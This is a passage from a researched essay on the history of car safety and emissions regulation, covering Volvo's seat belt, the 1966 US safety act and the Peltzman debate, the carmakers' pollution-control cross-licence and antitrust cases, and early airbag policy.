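Suppose a belt prevents 68% of severe injuries, and that 100 people would be severely injured if nobody wore one. In Volvo's data, about half of people wore belts before the law, which gives 50 + 50 × 0.32 = 66 injuries. At 90% use, there would be 10 + 90 × 0.32 = 39 injuries, or 41% fewer, which is close to Volvo's figure for drivers. Greater belt use is unlikely to explain all of the 67% fall for passengers, even if none of them had worn belts before, so chance or other changes probably contributed.

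### Volvo's reputation and the million lives

If Volvo gave the patent away, it gave up a chance to sell a safety feature that no rival could offer. But it still had commercial reasons to promote safety. According to Volvo Cars, Engellau saw the benefit of a distinct image for the company, and safety was the obvious choice. The mandates also cost Volvo little, because they required competitors to add equipment that Volvo already had.

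Volvo still benefits from the story. In Volvo Cars' *A Volvo Invention In All Cars* (2005), the company's North American head said there was "a little bit of 'Volvo'" in every vehicle on American roads. In a 1978 US government survey, 44.6% of Volvo drivers wore seat belts, compared with 18.5% of motorists in all cars with belts. This might be because Volvo's belts were more comfortable, or because its reputation attracted careful drivers. In either case, the figures don't show how many extra cars Volvo sold because of the belt.

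Volvo's most famous claim is that the belt has saved a million lives. The figure came from a Volvo research team in or shortly before 2002. In 2009 Volvo Cars admitted that an exact number is impossible because no worldwide statistics exist, and estimated just over a million. It also cited estimates that belts saved 15,200 lives in the United States in 2004 and 11,700 drivers in the European Union in 2005, together about 27,000 a year. A million lives in fifty years would average 20,000 a year. Far fewer people wore belts in the early decades, but these figures leave out European passengers and the rest of the world, so around a million is plausible. The figure is not a running count, though, because at 27,000 a year the total should have grown by almost 190,000 between 2002 and 2009, yet Volvo's estimate hardly changed.

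The figures for America and Europe also count lives saved by seat belts of any kind. If lap belts protect people nearly as well, as the Dutch study suggested, Bohlin's design accounts for only a small part of the total. Volvo Cars' *Safety* credits all one million lives to the company "waiving its patent rights". That would be true only if other carmakers would otherwise have fitted no belts, but several were already selling lap belts before Bohlin joined Volvo.

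## The 1966 US car safety law

Until the 1960s, American carmakers decided for themselves which safety devices to fit. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 gave the federal government the power and duty to set minimum safety standards for new cars. The first standards took effect in 1968 and mostly required devices that some carmakers already sold. Researchers still disagree about how many lives the standards saved.

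### From state belt rules to a federal law

The states acted first. Wisconsin passed a law in 1961 requiring seat belts in the front of new cars, and other states followed. By 1964, American carmakers were fitting front lap belts as standard nationwide, probably because that was simpler than building different cars for different states.

Congress regulated individual car parts before it regulated whole cars. A 1962 law set specifications for brake fluid, and a December 1963 law set safety standards for seat belts sold across state lines. The seat belt law addressed the faulty belts that Consumers Union had found in 1956, but it did not require anyone to install belts.

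The government also used its power as a customer. In 1964 Congress told the General Services Administration, which buys cars for federal agencies, to require safety features. The agency wrote standards for features such as padded instrument panels and belt anchorages. A carmaker could ignore the standards and lose the government's business, or it could build special cars for the government. But changing every car was often cheaper than running a separate production line, so a large buyer could influence what everyone else bought. The standards also gave regulators a starting point when Congress later wanted rules for all cars.

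Deaths among people in cars and light trucks rose from 28,183 in 1960 to 39,130 in 1966, according to Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which now sets the standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2017) describes the Act as a response to this rise.

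Ralph Nader, then a little-known lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. Its first chapter argued that the Chevrolet Corvair's rear suspension could make drivers lose control. (A 1972 federal study found that the early Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars.) The rest of the book accused the whole industry of neglecting what happens to people inside a car in a crash.

GM responded by having private detectives investigate Nader. They followed him and asked people who knew him about his politics and private life, on the pretext that he was being considered for a job. In March 1966 GM's president, James Roche, apologised to Nader at a hearing of Senator Abraham Ribicoff's subcommittee, which had been examining car safety since 1965. The affair made Nader famous and his book a bestseller. Both houses of Congress passed the safety bill unanimously that summer. The rising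 death toll might have led to a law eventually, but GM's conduct made it much harder for the industry to resist one.

The carmakers had mainly argued, as GM did in the 1950s, that drivers and roads were to blame for accidents. Nader and the crash researchers replied that a crash involves two collisions. The car hits something, and then the people inside hit the car. Even if a driver's mistake causes the first collision, the carmaker's design choices, such as how hard the steering column is, affect how badly people are hurt in the second.

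The reformers could accept that drivers were at fault and still argue for regulation. According to *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), by the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, people in 1966 assumed that motorists would keep misbehaving and that safety did not sell, a belief strengthened by Ford's retreat from its 1956 campaign. If both assumptions were right, neither better driving nor customer demand would make the roads safer, so the government had to step in.

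### How the Act works

The Act required the Secretary of Commerce to issue standards that were practicable, met the need for safety and were stated in objective terms. The U.S. Code's *§ 30111. Standards* still contains the same three requirements, although the Secretary of Transportation now issues the standards. They are performance standards, which set a result and leave the design to the manufacturer. For example, the steering column standard limits how far the column may move towards the driver in a crash test.

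New standards normally took effect between 180 days and a year after the government issued them. States could not keep a different standard on the same subject, so carmakers had one national rule to meet. However, Congress let any government set stricter standards for vehicles it bought for its own use. It also required that patents from research with more than minimal federal funding under the Act be freely available to the public.

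Carmakers certify their own cars, and the government does not approve a model before it goes on sale. The manufacturer attaches a permanent label stating that the car meets every standard, and the government can inspect factories, demand records and test cars.

The original fines were weak. A company could be fined up to $1,000 for each car that broke a standard, but no more than $400,000 for a related series of violations. A company that left a required $5 part out of 500,000 cars would save $2.5 million and pay at most $400,000 in fines. A court order was a more serious threat, because it could stop the company from selling the model. The manufacturer also had to repair or buy back any faulty cars that dealers had not yet sold. Meeting the standards did not protect a company from lawsuits by people its cars had injured.

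The Act also covered safety defects that broke no specific standard. A manufacturer that found one had to write to the car's first buyer by certified mail, describing the fault, the risk and how to repair it. If the government found the defect, it could order the manufacturer to send the letters. But the 1966 law did not make the manufacturer pay for the repair. Congress replaced the section on defects in October 1974, and manufacturers have had to offer a free remedy since then.

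### What the first standards required

Congress wanted the first standards by 31 January 1967, less than five months after the Act became law, and instructed the government to base them on "existing safety standards". The government issued twenty standards that day, drawing heavily on the federal purchasing rules and the recommendations of the Society of Automotive Engineers. Most applied to cars built from 1 January 1968.

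| Subject | Standards | Main requirements | What carmakers already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 3 | Lap belts for every seat, shoulder belts for the outer front seats of most cars, strong belts and anchorages | Front lap belts were standard; Volvo fitted three-point belts |
| Steering | 2 | Limits on the force on the driver's chest and on the column's movement | Several 1967 models had energy-absorbing columns |
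| Interior | 1 | Softer surfaces where people's heads might strike | Ford had sold padding since 1956 |
| Doors | 1 | Stronger locks and hinges | Most makers had strengthened theirs |
| Glass | 1 | Windscreens that heads are less likely to break through | Already on new cars by 1967 |
| Brakes | 2 | Some braking left if one hydraulic circuit fails; stronger hoses | Cadillac and American Motors had used dual circuits since 1962 |
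| Visibility and lights | 5 | Defrosters, wipers, mirrors, lamps, less glare | Ordinary equipment |
| Controls | 2 | Controls within reach, a uniform order of gears | Ordinary equipment |
| Seats, wheels and fuel tanks | 3 | Secure seats, no projecting hubcaps, limits on fuel leaks | Ordinary equipment |

Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* identifies five devices from this period: seat belts for everyone in the car, the energy-absorbing steering column, the penetration-resistant windscreen, the dual braking system and the padded instrument panel. All five were available on some new cars before the standards took effect. The first standards therefore made carmakers use existing devices more widely but forced hardly any invention. The belt rule was probably the most demanding, because few American cars had shoulder belts, though Volvos already had Bohlin's belt.

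Another NHTSA study, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (federal motor vehicle safety standards), by Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), tried to separate what the law caused from what companies did voluntarily. It counted the share of cars that had a device just before the government proposed requiring it as voluntary from then on, and any increase after the proposal as the standard's effect. In 2019 dollars, the average 1968 car had $352 of safety equipment that had not been standard on every 1965 car. Companies had added $258 of it voluntarily, and the standards accounted for the other $94.

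Some of that $258 was voluntary only in a loose sense. Between 1965 and 1967 carmakers faced Senate hearings, federal purchasing rules and a widely expected law. Equipment they added under that pressure still counts as voluntary if it came before a formal proposal. The law's share later grew to $1,604 out of $2,428 on the average 2019 car.

### Did drivers cancel out the gains?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the new standards had not reduced road deaths. Drivers weigh the risk of a crash against benefits such as saving time, so if a seat belt makes a crash less dangerous, some will drive faster or less carefully. Economists call this offsetting behaviour.

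Peltzman used data from the years before regulation to estimate how deaths depended on other factors, and predicted what the death rate would have been without the standards. The actual rate was no lower than his prediction. Engineering studies had implied that annual deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices. His figures suggested that the devices had saved some people in cars, but that there had been more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

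Suppose that, if everyone drove as before, 120 people would die without the safety devices and 100 would die with them. To offset the devices completely and bring deaths back to 120, drivers would need to have 20% more potentially fatal crashes. Some of the victims would be pedestrians, whom seat belts do not protect, so the standards would have made car owners safer while increasing harm to people outside the car.

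Critics attacked Peltzman's statistics. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt his equations and found them too unstable to make the kind of prediction his argument depended on. It also found that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily, left out important ones, and drawn conclusions about young drivers that did not match their actual accidents. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, argued that the deaths of pedestrians and motorcyclists did not fit the theory. When Robertson modeled cars and motorcycles separately and removed the measures he considered misleading, he found that regulation had reduced deaths.

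Later economists disagreed about the size of the offset. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) estimated the same basic model with better data and found little or no offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some, but concluded that the devices' direct benefits seemed to "swamp" it. In *Buckle up or slow down?* (1993), Chirinko and Harper thought the offset was large enough to matter, although they could not measure it precisely. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) reported that most tests up to then had found at least some offsetting.

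Peltzman has since called his study "a primitive piece of work". In Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says that his critics accept the basic theory and that the debate is now about how large the response is in particular cases. That summarises the economists' results fairly, but not those of Robertson, who also rejected the theory of driver behaviour. Few of these researchers support the claim that made the 1975 paper famous, that the offset was complete.

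Peltzman might also have found no benefit simply because it was still small. By Kahane's later count, safety equipment prevented only about 5% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred among people in cars and light trucks in 1972, because many older cars were still on the road and most people did not wear their belts. The engineering studies had predicted a much larger benefit. A 5% change is hard to detect in national totals that also depend on the economy, the price of fuel and the number of teenage drivers.

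### NHTSA's count of lives saved

Kahane estimated that safety equipment saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. He reached this figure by combining NHTSA's evaluations of individual devices, rather than inferring it from the falling national death rate. The evaluations mostly compared crashes of cars built just before and just after a model received the device.

One of his examples starts with 1,000 drivers killed in frontal crashes with other vehicles, in cars with 1960 equipment:

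| Equipment added | Reduction in remaining deaths | Deaths left | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,000 | |
| Energy-absorbing steering column | 12.1% | 879 | 121 |
| Three-point belt, worn | 42% | 510 | 369 |
| Frontal airbag | 25.3% | 381 | 129 |

The model runs this calculation backwards. It starts with 381 actual deaths in cars with all three devices, removes the devices one at a time, and calculates that 1,000 people would have died without them. NHTSA has a record of every fatal crash since 1975, so Kahane could do this for each death. He also extended the method to earlier years.

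The number of lives saved each year by car safety devices rose from 115 in 1960 to 27,621 in 2012. Seat belts accounted for 15,485 of the 2012 total, more than all the other devices combined. The 1968 belt rule was only part of the reason for this increase. The annual total stayed near 4,000 from 1978 to 1983 because belt use was falling. It then rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, after states began requiring people to wear the belts already in their cars.

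In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) revive Peltzman's objection in a different form. They argue that crash records cannot show a device's true effect because the records leave out everyone who did not crash. Suppose that 100 out of every 10,000 drivers without belts crash each year, and two of them die. Suppose also that belts halve the risk of dying in a crash, but that drivers who wear them take more risks, so 120 out of every 10,000 crash and 1.2 die. Crash records would show a 50% reduction in deaths per crash, but deaths per driver would fall by only 40%. Careful people may also be more likely to wear belts, which is the same problem that weakened Volvo's 1967 study.

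This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 613,501, but a much weaker reason to think that the equipment achieved nothing. Kahane reports that deaths per mile among people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. He attributes a 56% reduction to safety equipment and a 57% reduction to everything else, including better roads, laws against drunk driving, faster medical care and fewer young drivers. (The two reductions multiply, leaving 0.44 × 0.43 = 19% of the original rate.) By this estimate, the carmakers who blamed drivers and roads in 1966 were partly right, since the other factors lowered the death rate about as much as safety equipment did.

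Most of the improvement from better equipment came after 1983, when most of the improvement from other changes had already happened. Between 1983 and 2012 the death rate fell by about 57%. If drivers had cancelled out all the benefits of better equipment, other changes would have had to produce that entire fall. That seems unlikely, although drivers may still have offset some of the benefits.

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives a newer total of more than 860,000 deaths prevented from 1968 to 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019 alone. It puts the benefits at $17.3 trillion and the costs at about $1 trillion. Most of the benefit is the value society places on longer and healthier lives. Avoided economic losses, such as medical bills and lost work, make up $3.7 trillion.

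NHTSA is too generous in crediting its standards with all these lives, because the totals include equipment that companies fitted before they had to. Simons and colleagues attribute 63% of the net benefits to the standards and the rest to voluntary fitting. That share may be too high, because their method assumes that, without a standard, no more companies would have adopted a device after the government proposed to require it. On the other hand, the method doesn't credit the law with devices that companies introduced in the hope of avoiding regulation.

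### From standards to recalls

After the first standards, the regulators became more ambitious. Mashaw and Harfst write that until 1974 NHTSA worked mainly by setting standards, some of which required technology that the industry had no plans to introduce. The airbag rule was the most contested. Carmakers resisted fiercely. By the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped writing new standards and turned to recalls, in which a manufacturer repairs defects in cars it has already sold.

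Mashaw and Harfst's explanation begins with the courts. Under the 1966 Act, a company that objected to a standard had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it, and could do so before it had to comply. NHTSA then had to defend its predictions about a device that might not yet be in wide use. In a recall case, it had to show only that a particular car had a dangerous fault. NHTSA suffered serious defeats over its standards, while judges supported its recalls, and Congress signaled the same preference. The publisher's summary of *The Struggle for Auto Safety* therefore blames the legal environment rather than pressure from the industry. However, Mashaw and Harfst's later article includes the industry's "implacable" opposition among the agency's difficulties.

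The change matters because a standard can raise the level of safety in every new car, while a recall only restores a faulty car to the level its maker had intended. Mashaw and Harfst find that recalls have had no demonstrable effect on overall safety, even though NHTSA has in some years recalled more vehicles than Americans bought new. McDonald (2009), in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?*, wrote that nobody, including NHTSA, knew whether the benefits justified the costs. Recalls could still be useful if the possibility of an expensive one makes companies more careful, but that effect would be difficult to measure.

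The law professor Cary Coglianese disputes the account of a retreat. He told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the evidence does not support claims of a slowdown in standards and a surge in recalls. Cost figures from Simons and colleagues give each side some support. The equipment that standards added to the average car cost $327 in 1976 and $301 in 1985, which fits a decade with few new demands, though part of the fall reflects cheaper manufacturing. But the figure rose to $887 by 2002, during the years that Mashaw and Harfst call the "Ice Age" of rulemaking. Much of that increase probably came from the airbag rule, which NHTSA had issued earlier and carmakers were still carrying out.

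NHTSA began writing more standards again around 2000, after Congress ordered it to. Mashaw and Harfst find that these newer standards mostly required technology that carmakers were already installing in large numbers or planned to install. Companies had little reason to fight such rules in court. Some of the devices might have reached nearly every car without the standards, and waiting for the industry to adopt them first may have led to avoidable deaths.

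## When carmakers agreed not to compete on pollution controls

Exhaust fumes mostly harm people other than the car's owner, so buyers have little reason to pay for a device that cleans the exhaust. In 1955 American carmakers agreed to share their patents on pollution controls free of charge, which should have helped the technology spread. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused them of using their cooperation to delay it. The carmakers denied this and settled without a trial, so the evidence is incomplete. A European case over diesel exhaust, which ended in 2021, is clearer because the companies admitted taking part.

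### The 1955 agreement

The carmakers made their agreement on 1 July 1955 through the Automobile Manufacturers Association, the trade body that was also looking for a common position on seat belts. The agreement was a cross-licence that let each company use the others' patents. The court order that later ended it, reprinted in the State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), shows that the licences were royalty-free and covered patents the companies obtained in later years, and that the companies also exchanged technical reports.

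Pooling had a benefit. GM developed a "blow-by" device, which cost the buyer $5 to $10 and feeds unburned fuel from the crankcase back into the engine instead of letting it escape. According to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, a news report on the government's suit, all cars had the device from the 1963 models onwards, and GM collected no royalties.

Volvo opened its seat belt patent after it had developed the belt. The 1955 agreement also covered pollution controls that nobody had started to develop. A company that paid to develop a new exhaust control knew in advance that its rivals would get it for free, and that it would lose little if a rival developed one first.

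Suppose a state will require an exhaust control as soon as someone has one that works, and buyers pay nothing extra for clean exhaust. Two carmakers can each spend 10 to develop a control. If only one does, the other must pay it 15 in royalties. The table shows one company's gain or loss, using these invented numbers.

| | Both develop one | This company alone does | Only the rival does | Neither does | Result |
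|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each charges for its patents | −10 | 5 | −15 | 0 | Both develop one |
| They share all patents free | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 | Neither does |
| They share, but an outside supplier has a device | −10 | −10 | 0 | −15 | One of them does |

When patents earn royalties, each company does better by developing a device, whatever its rival does. It gains 5 instead of 0 if the rival does nothing, and loses 10 instead of 15 if the rival develops one too. Under free sharing, development always costs 10 and earns nothing, so neither company develops a device. Both companies prefer free sharing, because with royalties they would each lose 10. The people who breathe the exhaust are worse off, but they have no say in the agreement. An outside supplier gives a company a reason to develop a device even under free sharing, because if neither company does, each must pay the supplier 15.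 One of them can avoid that by spending 10, and the other gets the result free.

In this example, free sharing is enough to stop the companies from inventing, even without a secret promise to go slow. But the example is too simple, because companies sometimes keep inventing under such an agreement. Chrysler developed its own exhaust system while the cross-licence was in force.

### California approves devices from outside suppliers

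California's Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board tested exhaust controls against state limits of 275 parts per million of hydrocarbons and 1.5% carbon monoxide. State law required the board to exempt any class of vehicle for which no device was available. Carmakers therefore had a reason to say that a device was impossible, and the board's best evidence against them would be a device built by someone else.

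Four pairs of outside companies set out to do that. Three pairs designed catalytic converters, and the fourth designed an afterburner that burned off pollutants in a flame. The dates below come from board resolutions in General Motors' *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971). The carmakers' lawyers compiled the appendix for their defence, but the California Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board's *Resolutions Index* gives the same dates for the suppliers' applications.

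| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February to September 1961 | The outside suppliers apply for approval |
| 11 July 1963 | Chrysler applies |
| 17 June 1964 | The board approves all four outside devices |
| 12 August 1964 | GM, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors have promised to meet the limits on most 1966 models |
| September and October 1964 | Ford, GM and American Motors apply |
| 18 November 1964 | The board approves Chrysler's system |
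| 14 July 1965 | The board approves the other three carmakers' systems |
| 15 September 1965 | The board restricts its approval of the outside devices |

After the June decision, Commercial Motor's *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California* reported that vehicles sold in California would have to carry an exhaust purifier from 1966. The Justice Department later alleged that car executives had lied when they called it "technologically impossible" to fit new exhaust controls to all 1966 models. Within eight weeks of the board's decision, the four companies had promised controls on most of those models. The board eventually exempted only about 2% of American-made vehicles.

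Nobody could have developed an exhaust control in eight weeks, so the carmakers must have been closer to one than they had admitted. Chrysler's system was largely a set of engine adjustments, including a leaner fuel mixture and later ignition at idle. The other three companies' systems pumped air into the exhaust ports. The timing strongly suggests that competition from outside suppliers, backed by a legal requirement, made the carmakers move faster.

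It is weaker evidence of a conspiracy. Chrysler had applied almost a year before the board approved any outside device, so at least one carmaker was already working seriously on the problem. The others may have decided separately to wait, since none could expect to profit from going first.

The outside suppliers gained little from their success. Time reports that the carmakers rejected W. R. Grace's and American Machine and Foundry's devices and adopted two systems of their own. They may have had good engineering reasons. The board's staff had warned that there was too little durability data for the American Machine and Foundry device beyond 12,000 miles. In 1965 the legislature ruled out compulsory annual servicing, and the board then doubted that the outside devices would still meet the limits after a year on the road.

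The used-car market was no better. The legislature had capped the price of a device at $65, including installation, but one approved device cost about $85 to $90. A Los Angeles pollution official told legislators that another supplier, Norris Thermador, wanted assurance before it invested millions of dollars in production.

### The 1969 suit and settlement

The Justice Department sued GM, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association on 10 January 1969. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970) summarises the charge as a conspiracy to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them from others. The government alleged, for example, that the companies could have fitted the blow-by device nationwide a year earlier but had agreed to wait.

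It also accused them of using the cross-licence to limit what they paid outside inventors. The settlement banned the carmakers from jointly valuing an outsider's patents and from buying patent rights only if the other carmakers could have them on equally good terms. These practices could have limited payments because an inventor would in effect have faced a single buyer instead of four carmakers who might bid against each other.

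The companies had a reasonable defence of joint work in general, but it did not answer the charge that they had agreed on a delay. Time notes that the federal government had encouraged them to cooperate on pollution, and Chrysler said that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" such efforts. In August 1964, California's board had also formally congratulated the four carmakers on their basic research and on voluntarily fitting crankcase controls to their 1961 California cars. Pooling probably did help spread the blow-by device, but companies can share a device without agreeing on when to install it.

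A grand jury investigated for eighteen months before the suit and returned no indictment. In *Smelly Business*, Nader writes that the Johnson administration had decided against criminal charges. After eight months of negotiation, the two sides agreed on a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, and the judge approved it on 29 October 1969. The companies admitted nothing. GM's lawyer later said the companies had settled to free their experts to work on pollution.

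Several states and cities objected because they wanted a trial or an admission of liability, which would have helped them claim triple damages. The judge refused, and the U.S. Supreme Court (1970) upheld his decision the following March. Many of the states and cities sued the carmakers separately, but according to Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976), a federal appeals court dismissed the suits of 22 states and other plaintiffs. None of these cases established that the companies had conspired.

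The decree gave the carmakers 120 days to leave the cross-licence. They also had to license the patents already covered by it, royalty-free, to anyone who asked. This made existing inventions more widely available and again let a company profit from a new one.

It is hard to tell whether this sped up the technology, because Congress soon passed a much stronger law. The 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act required cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 1975. In July 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that carmakers had significantly increased their research since the amendments passed and were already achieving lower emissions in the laboratory. The companies said nobody yet knew how to meet the 1976 limit on nitrogen oxides. Sceptics at the agency's hearings pointed out that industry had resisted earlier deadlines and then met them.

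### The European diesel case

In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had broken competition law while developing a system for cleaning diesel exhaust. The system removes harmful nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. A car that cleans its exhaust more thoroughly uses more AdBlue, so it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

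On 25 June 2009 the three companies agreed to use small AdBlue tanks that would last 10,000 km, according to the European Commission's official summary of the decision (2021). They also exchanged estimates of average AdBlue consumption. With a 10-litre tank, for example, a car could use an average of one litre every 1,000 km. A company that wanted to inject twice as much would need a 20-litre tank, or its customers would have to refill every 5,000 km. Once each company knew its rivals' plans, it had less reason to fear that one of them would offer a cleaner car.

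The conduct lasted until 1 October 2014. The fines totalled €875,189,000, according to the Commission's announcement, which CleanTechnica republished as *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*. Volkswagen's share was about €502 million, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*, and BMW's was €372.8 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, and by another 10% because the companies settled.

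The Commission did not decide whether the cars met legal emission limits, and it found no sign that the companies had coordinated the use of illegal software to cheat emission tests. It treated the agreement as unlawful by its nature, so it did not have to prove any effect on the cars. The case therefore gives no estimate of how much extra pollution the agreement caused.

BMW argues that it caused no harm. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, its spokesman, Rebstock, says that the talks were meant to help the oil industry build a network for refilling AdBlue and were not secret. He adds that BMW fitted much larger AdBlue tanks than the group had agreed on, often two per car, and that the Commission recognised this. If so, the agreement did not limit BMW's own designs, but it could still have reassured the other companies that they would face little competition on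 clean exhaust.

### Helpful and harmful sharing

American and European authorities allowed rivals to keep cooperating on many things. The table combines the 1969 decree with *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter in which the European Commission's competition department explained which parts of the diesel project it accepted.

| Case | Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Patents | Licences for specific existing patents | Cross-licences that include future patents |
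| US | Research | Sharing basic research and test methods | Sharing confidential applied research |
| US | Timing | Each company chooses when to fit a device | Agreeing to delay fitting it |
| Europe | Design | A standard AdBlue filler neck, minimum quality requirements for parts | Coordinated tank sizes and refill ranges |
| Europe | Data | Anonymous, combined figures for expected AdBlue demand | Exchanging assumed average AdBlue consumption |

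The European cases differ mainly in whether a company is still free to outdo its rivals and benefit from it. A standard filler neck lets drivers use any bottle or pump and has no apparent effect on how well the system cleans. Any company can exceed a minimum quality requirement. An agreed tank size is closer to an upper limit, like the carmakers' unpublished 1955 report that would have kept seat belts off the market.

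The two authorities differed on joint lobbying. The American decree barred carmakers from jointly telling a regulator whether they could meet a proposed emission or safety standard, unless the regulator had asked for a joint statement. A regulator can learn what the most capable company can do if each one answers separately, while a joint answer may reflect only what the least willing company will accept. The European officials allowed carmakers to prepare a common position on future laws, provided they did not use the discussions to coordinate what they sold.

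American policy later became more permissive too. The *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California expressly allowed joint research and development. Companies only had to send the government a copy of any cross-licence covering future patents. Agreements to delay installing a device or not to give regulators individual statements remained illegal. The modified decree expired after five years.

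Sharing future inventions was probably less risky by then, because federal law already set emission limits. In the earlier example, free sharing stops development only because companies lose nothing by failing to act. A legal deadline with a large enough penalty has the same effect as the outside supplier. At least one company must then develop a device, and sharing lets the others adopt it without repeating the work.

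## Airbags: thirty years from the first proposed rule to universal fitting

An airbag is a cushion folded into a car's steering wheel or dashboard. When a sensor detects that the car is slowing violently, gas fills the bag within about a twentieth of a second, according to Automotive Fleet. The bag then deflates, so the person sinks into it and slows down more gently. John Hetrick applied for the first patent on a car airbag in 1952. In 1969 the US government first proposed a rule that would have led carmakers to fit airbags, and a later law required them in the front of every new car and light truck by the 1999 model year.

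Between the airbag's invention and its universal fitting, most carmakers fought it and then competed to sell it. The most detailed history is *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005). Albaum admits he is not neutral. He worked for an insurer that campaigned for airbags, and sat on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund to test and rate cars.

### A substitute for belts that people did not wear

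In the early 1970s, IIHS observers found that only 16% of drivers in large cities and 9% in small ones wore lap belts. NHTSA therefore wanted "passive restraints", which protect people without their having to do anything. The two main kinds were the airbag and the automatic belt, which hangs from the door and closes around the person when the door shuts.

Carmakers replied that ordinary belts worked just as well if people wore them. In 1973 four GM engineers reviewed 706 fatal crashes and estimated that lap and shoulder belts would have saved 31% of those killed if everyone had worn them, and that airbags alone would have saved 18%. An actuary from the insurer Allstate objected that the sample contained too many severe single-car crashes.

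Even GM's figures favoured airbags at the time. If 16% of people wear belts, belts save 5% of the victims (0.16 × 31%), far fewer than the 18% that airbags would save. Belts would match airbags if 58% of people wore them (18 ÷ 31). At the 75% that Australia's belt law had achieved in Melbourne and other urban parts of Victoria, belts would save 23%, more than airbags and at a much lower price. The dispute therefore depended largely on whether Americans could be made to wear belts. At least twelve state legislatures considered requiring it in 1972, but none passed a law.

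### The appeal to Nixon and the ignition interlock

In March 1971 NHTSA ordered carmakers to provide automatic protection in front seats from August 1973. GM thought it could probably comply if the agency changed some of the tests. Ford, Chrysler and American Motors challenged the order in court.

Ford also went to the White House, where Henry Ford II and the company's president, Lee Iacocca, met President Nixon on 27 April. Nixon taped the conversation. According to the transcript published with PBS's *Rollover*, Iacocca said that safety equipment already added $150 to the price of a car and that airbags would help raise this to about $400. He warned that Japanese carmakers, which paid much lower wages, would take Ford's customers. He also said that thousands of people wrote to Ford about repairs but nobody wrote about safety. Nixon called his own views on such matters "extremely pro-business",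 but said he would not judge the airbag until he had heard the other side.

Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman later testified that Nixon told him to have Transportation Secretary John Volpe stop the rule. Volpe protested in writing, and Nixon overruled him. White House memos that Albaum found in the National Archives support this account. That October the department moved the deadline to August 1975. According to one memo to Nixon, the carmakers found the new rule "entirely acceptable" but would say in public that they wanted a later date.

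In the meantime, carmakers could fit an ignition interlock, which stopped the car from starting until people in the front seats fastened their belts. Most 1974 models had one. Ford had promoted the idea, although there is no direct evidence that the White House suggested it.

IIHS found that 44% of drivers in cars with the interlock wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 8% in cars that only buzzed and flashed a light. But drivers hated the interlock, especially when it broke down and stranded them, and many had it disconnected. The House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, and a ban on it became law in October 1974. Congress also gave itself the power to veto any future rule that required more than seat belts. For the next decade, regulators worried that airbags would cause a similar backlash.

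### GM's unsold airbag cars

GM's president, Edward Cole, supported offering airbags as an option. The company planned to build 100,000 cars with them for the 1974 model year and a million the year after. It cut those targets to 50,000 and 100,000, saying that NHTSA had settled the specifications for its crash-test dummy too late. An appeals court had ruled that the agency could force companies to develop new technology, but that its dummy was too loosely defined. GM sold only about 10,000 airbag cars to the public, all large Buicks, Oldsmobiles and Cadillacs, and dropped the option after 1976. It said it had lost $250 on each airbag system.

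GM took the poor sales as proof that the public did not want airbags. In its survey of 475 people who bought large Oldsmobiles in 1975, 68% were at least somewhat aware of the option, 11% had considered it and 3% had bought it. Allstate's general counsel questioned whether GM had been committed to marketing the airbag, and Ralph Nader blamed the company's "callous bookkeepers". Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System Marketing Effort* (1983), a study for NHTSA, concluded that a seller first had to calm buyers' fears and doubts about the device.

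Both sides were partly right. Ignorance alone cannot explain the low sales, because fewer than one in twenty buyers who knew of the option chose it. But the oil crisis had cut sales of large cars, the only ones with airbags. Price also mattered a lot. Only 1% of those surveyed had a great deal of interest in an airbag at $300, but about a third did at $100. GM could lower its costs only by making many more airbags, and it would not do that without more customers. Suppliers had the same problem. Allied Chemical said it did not expect to produce airbag equipment on a meaningful scale unless the government required it.

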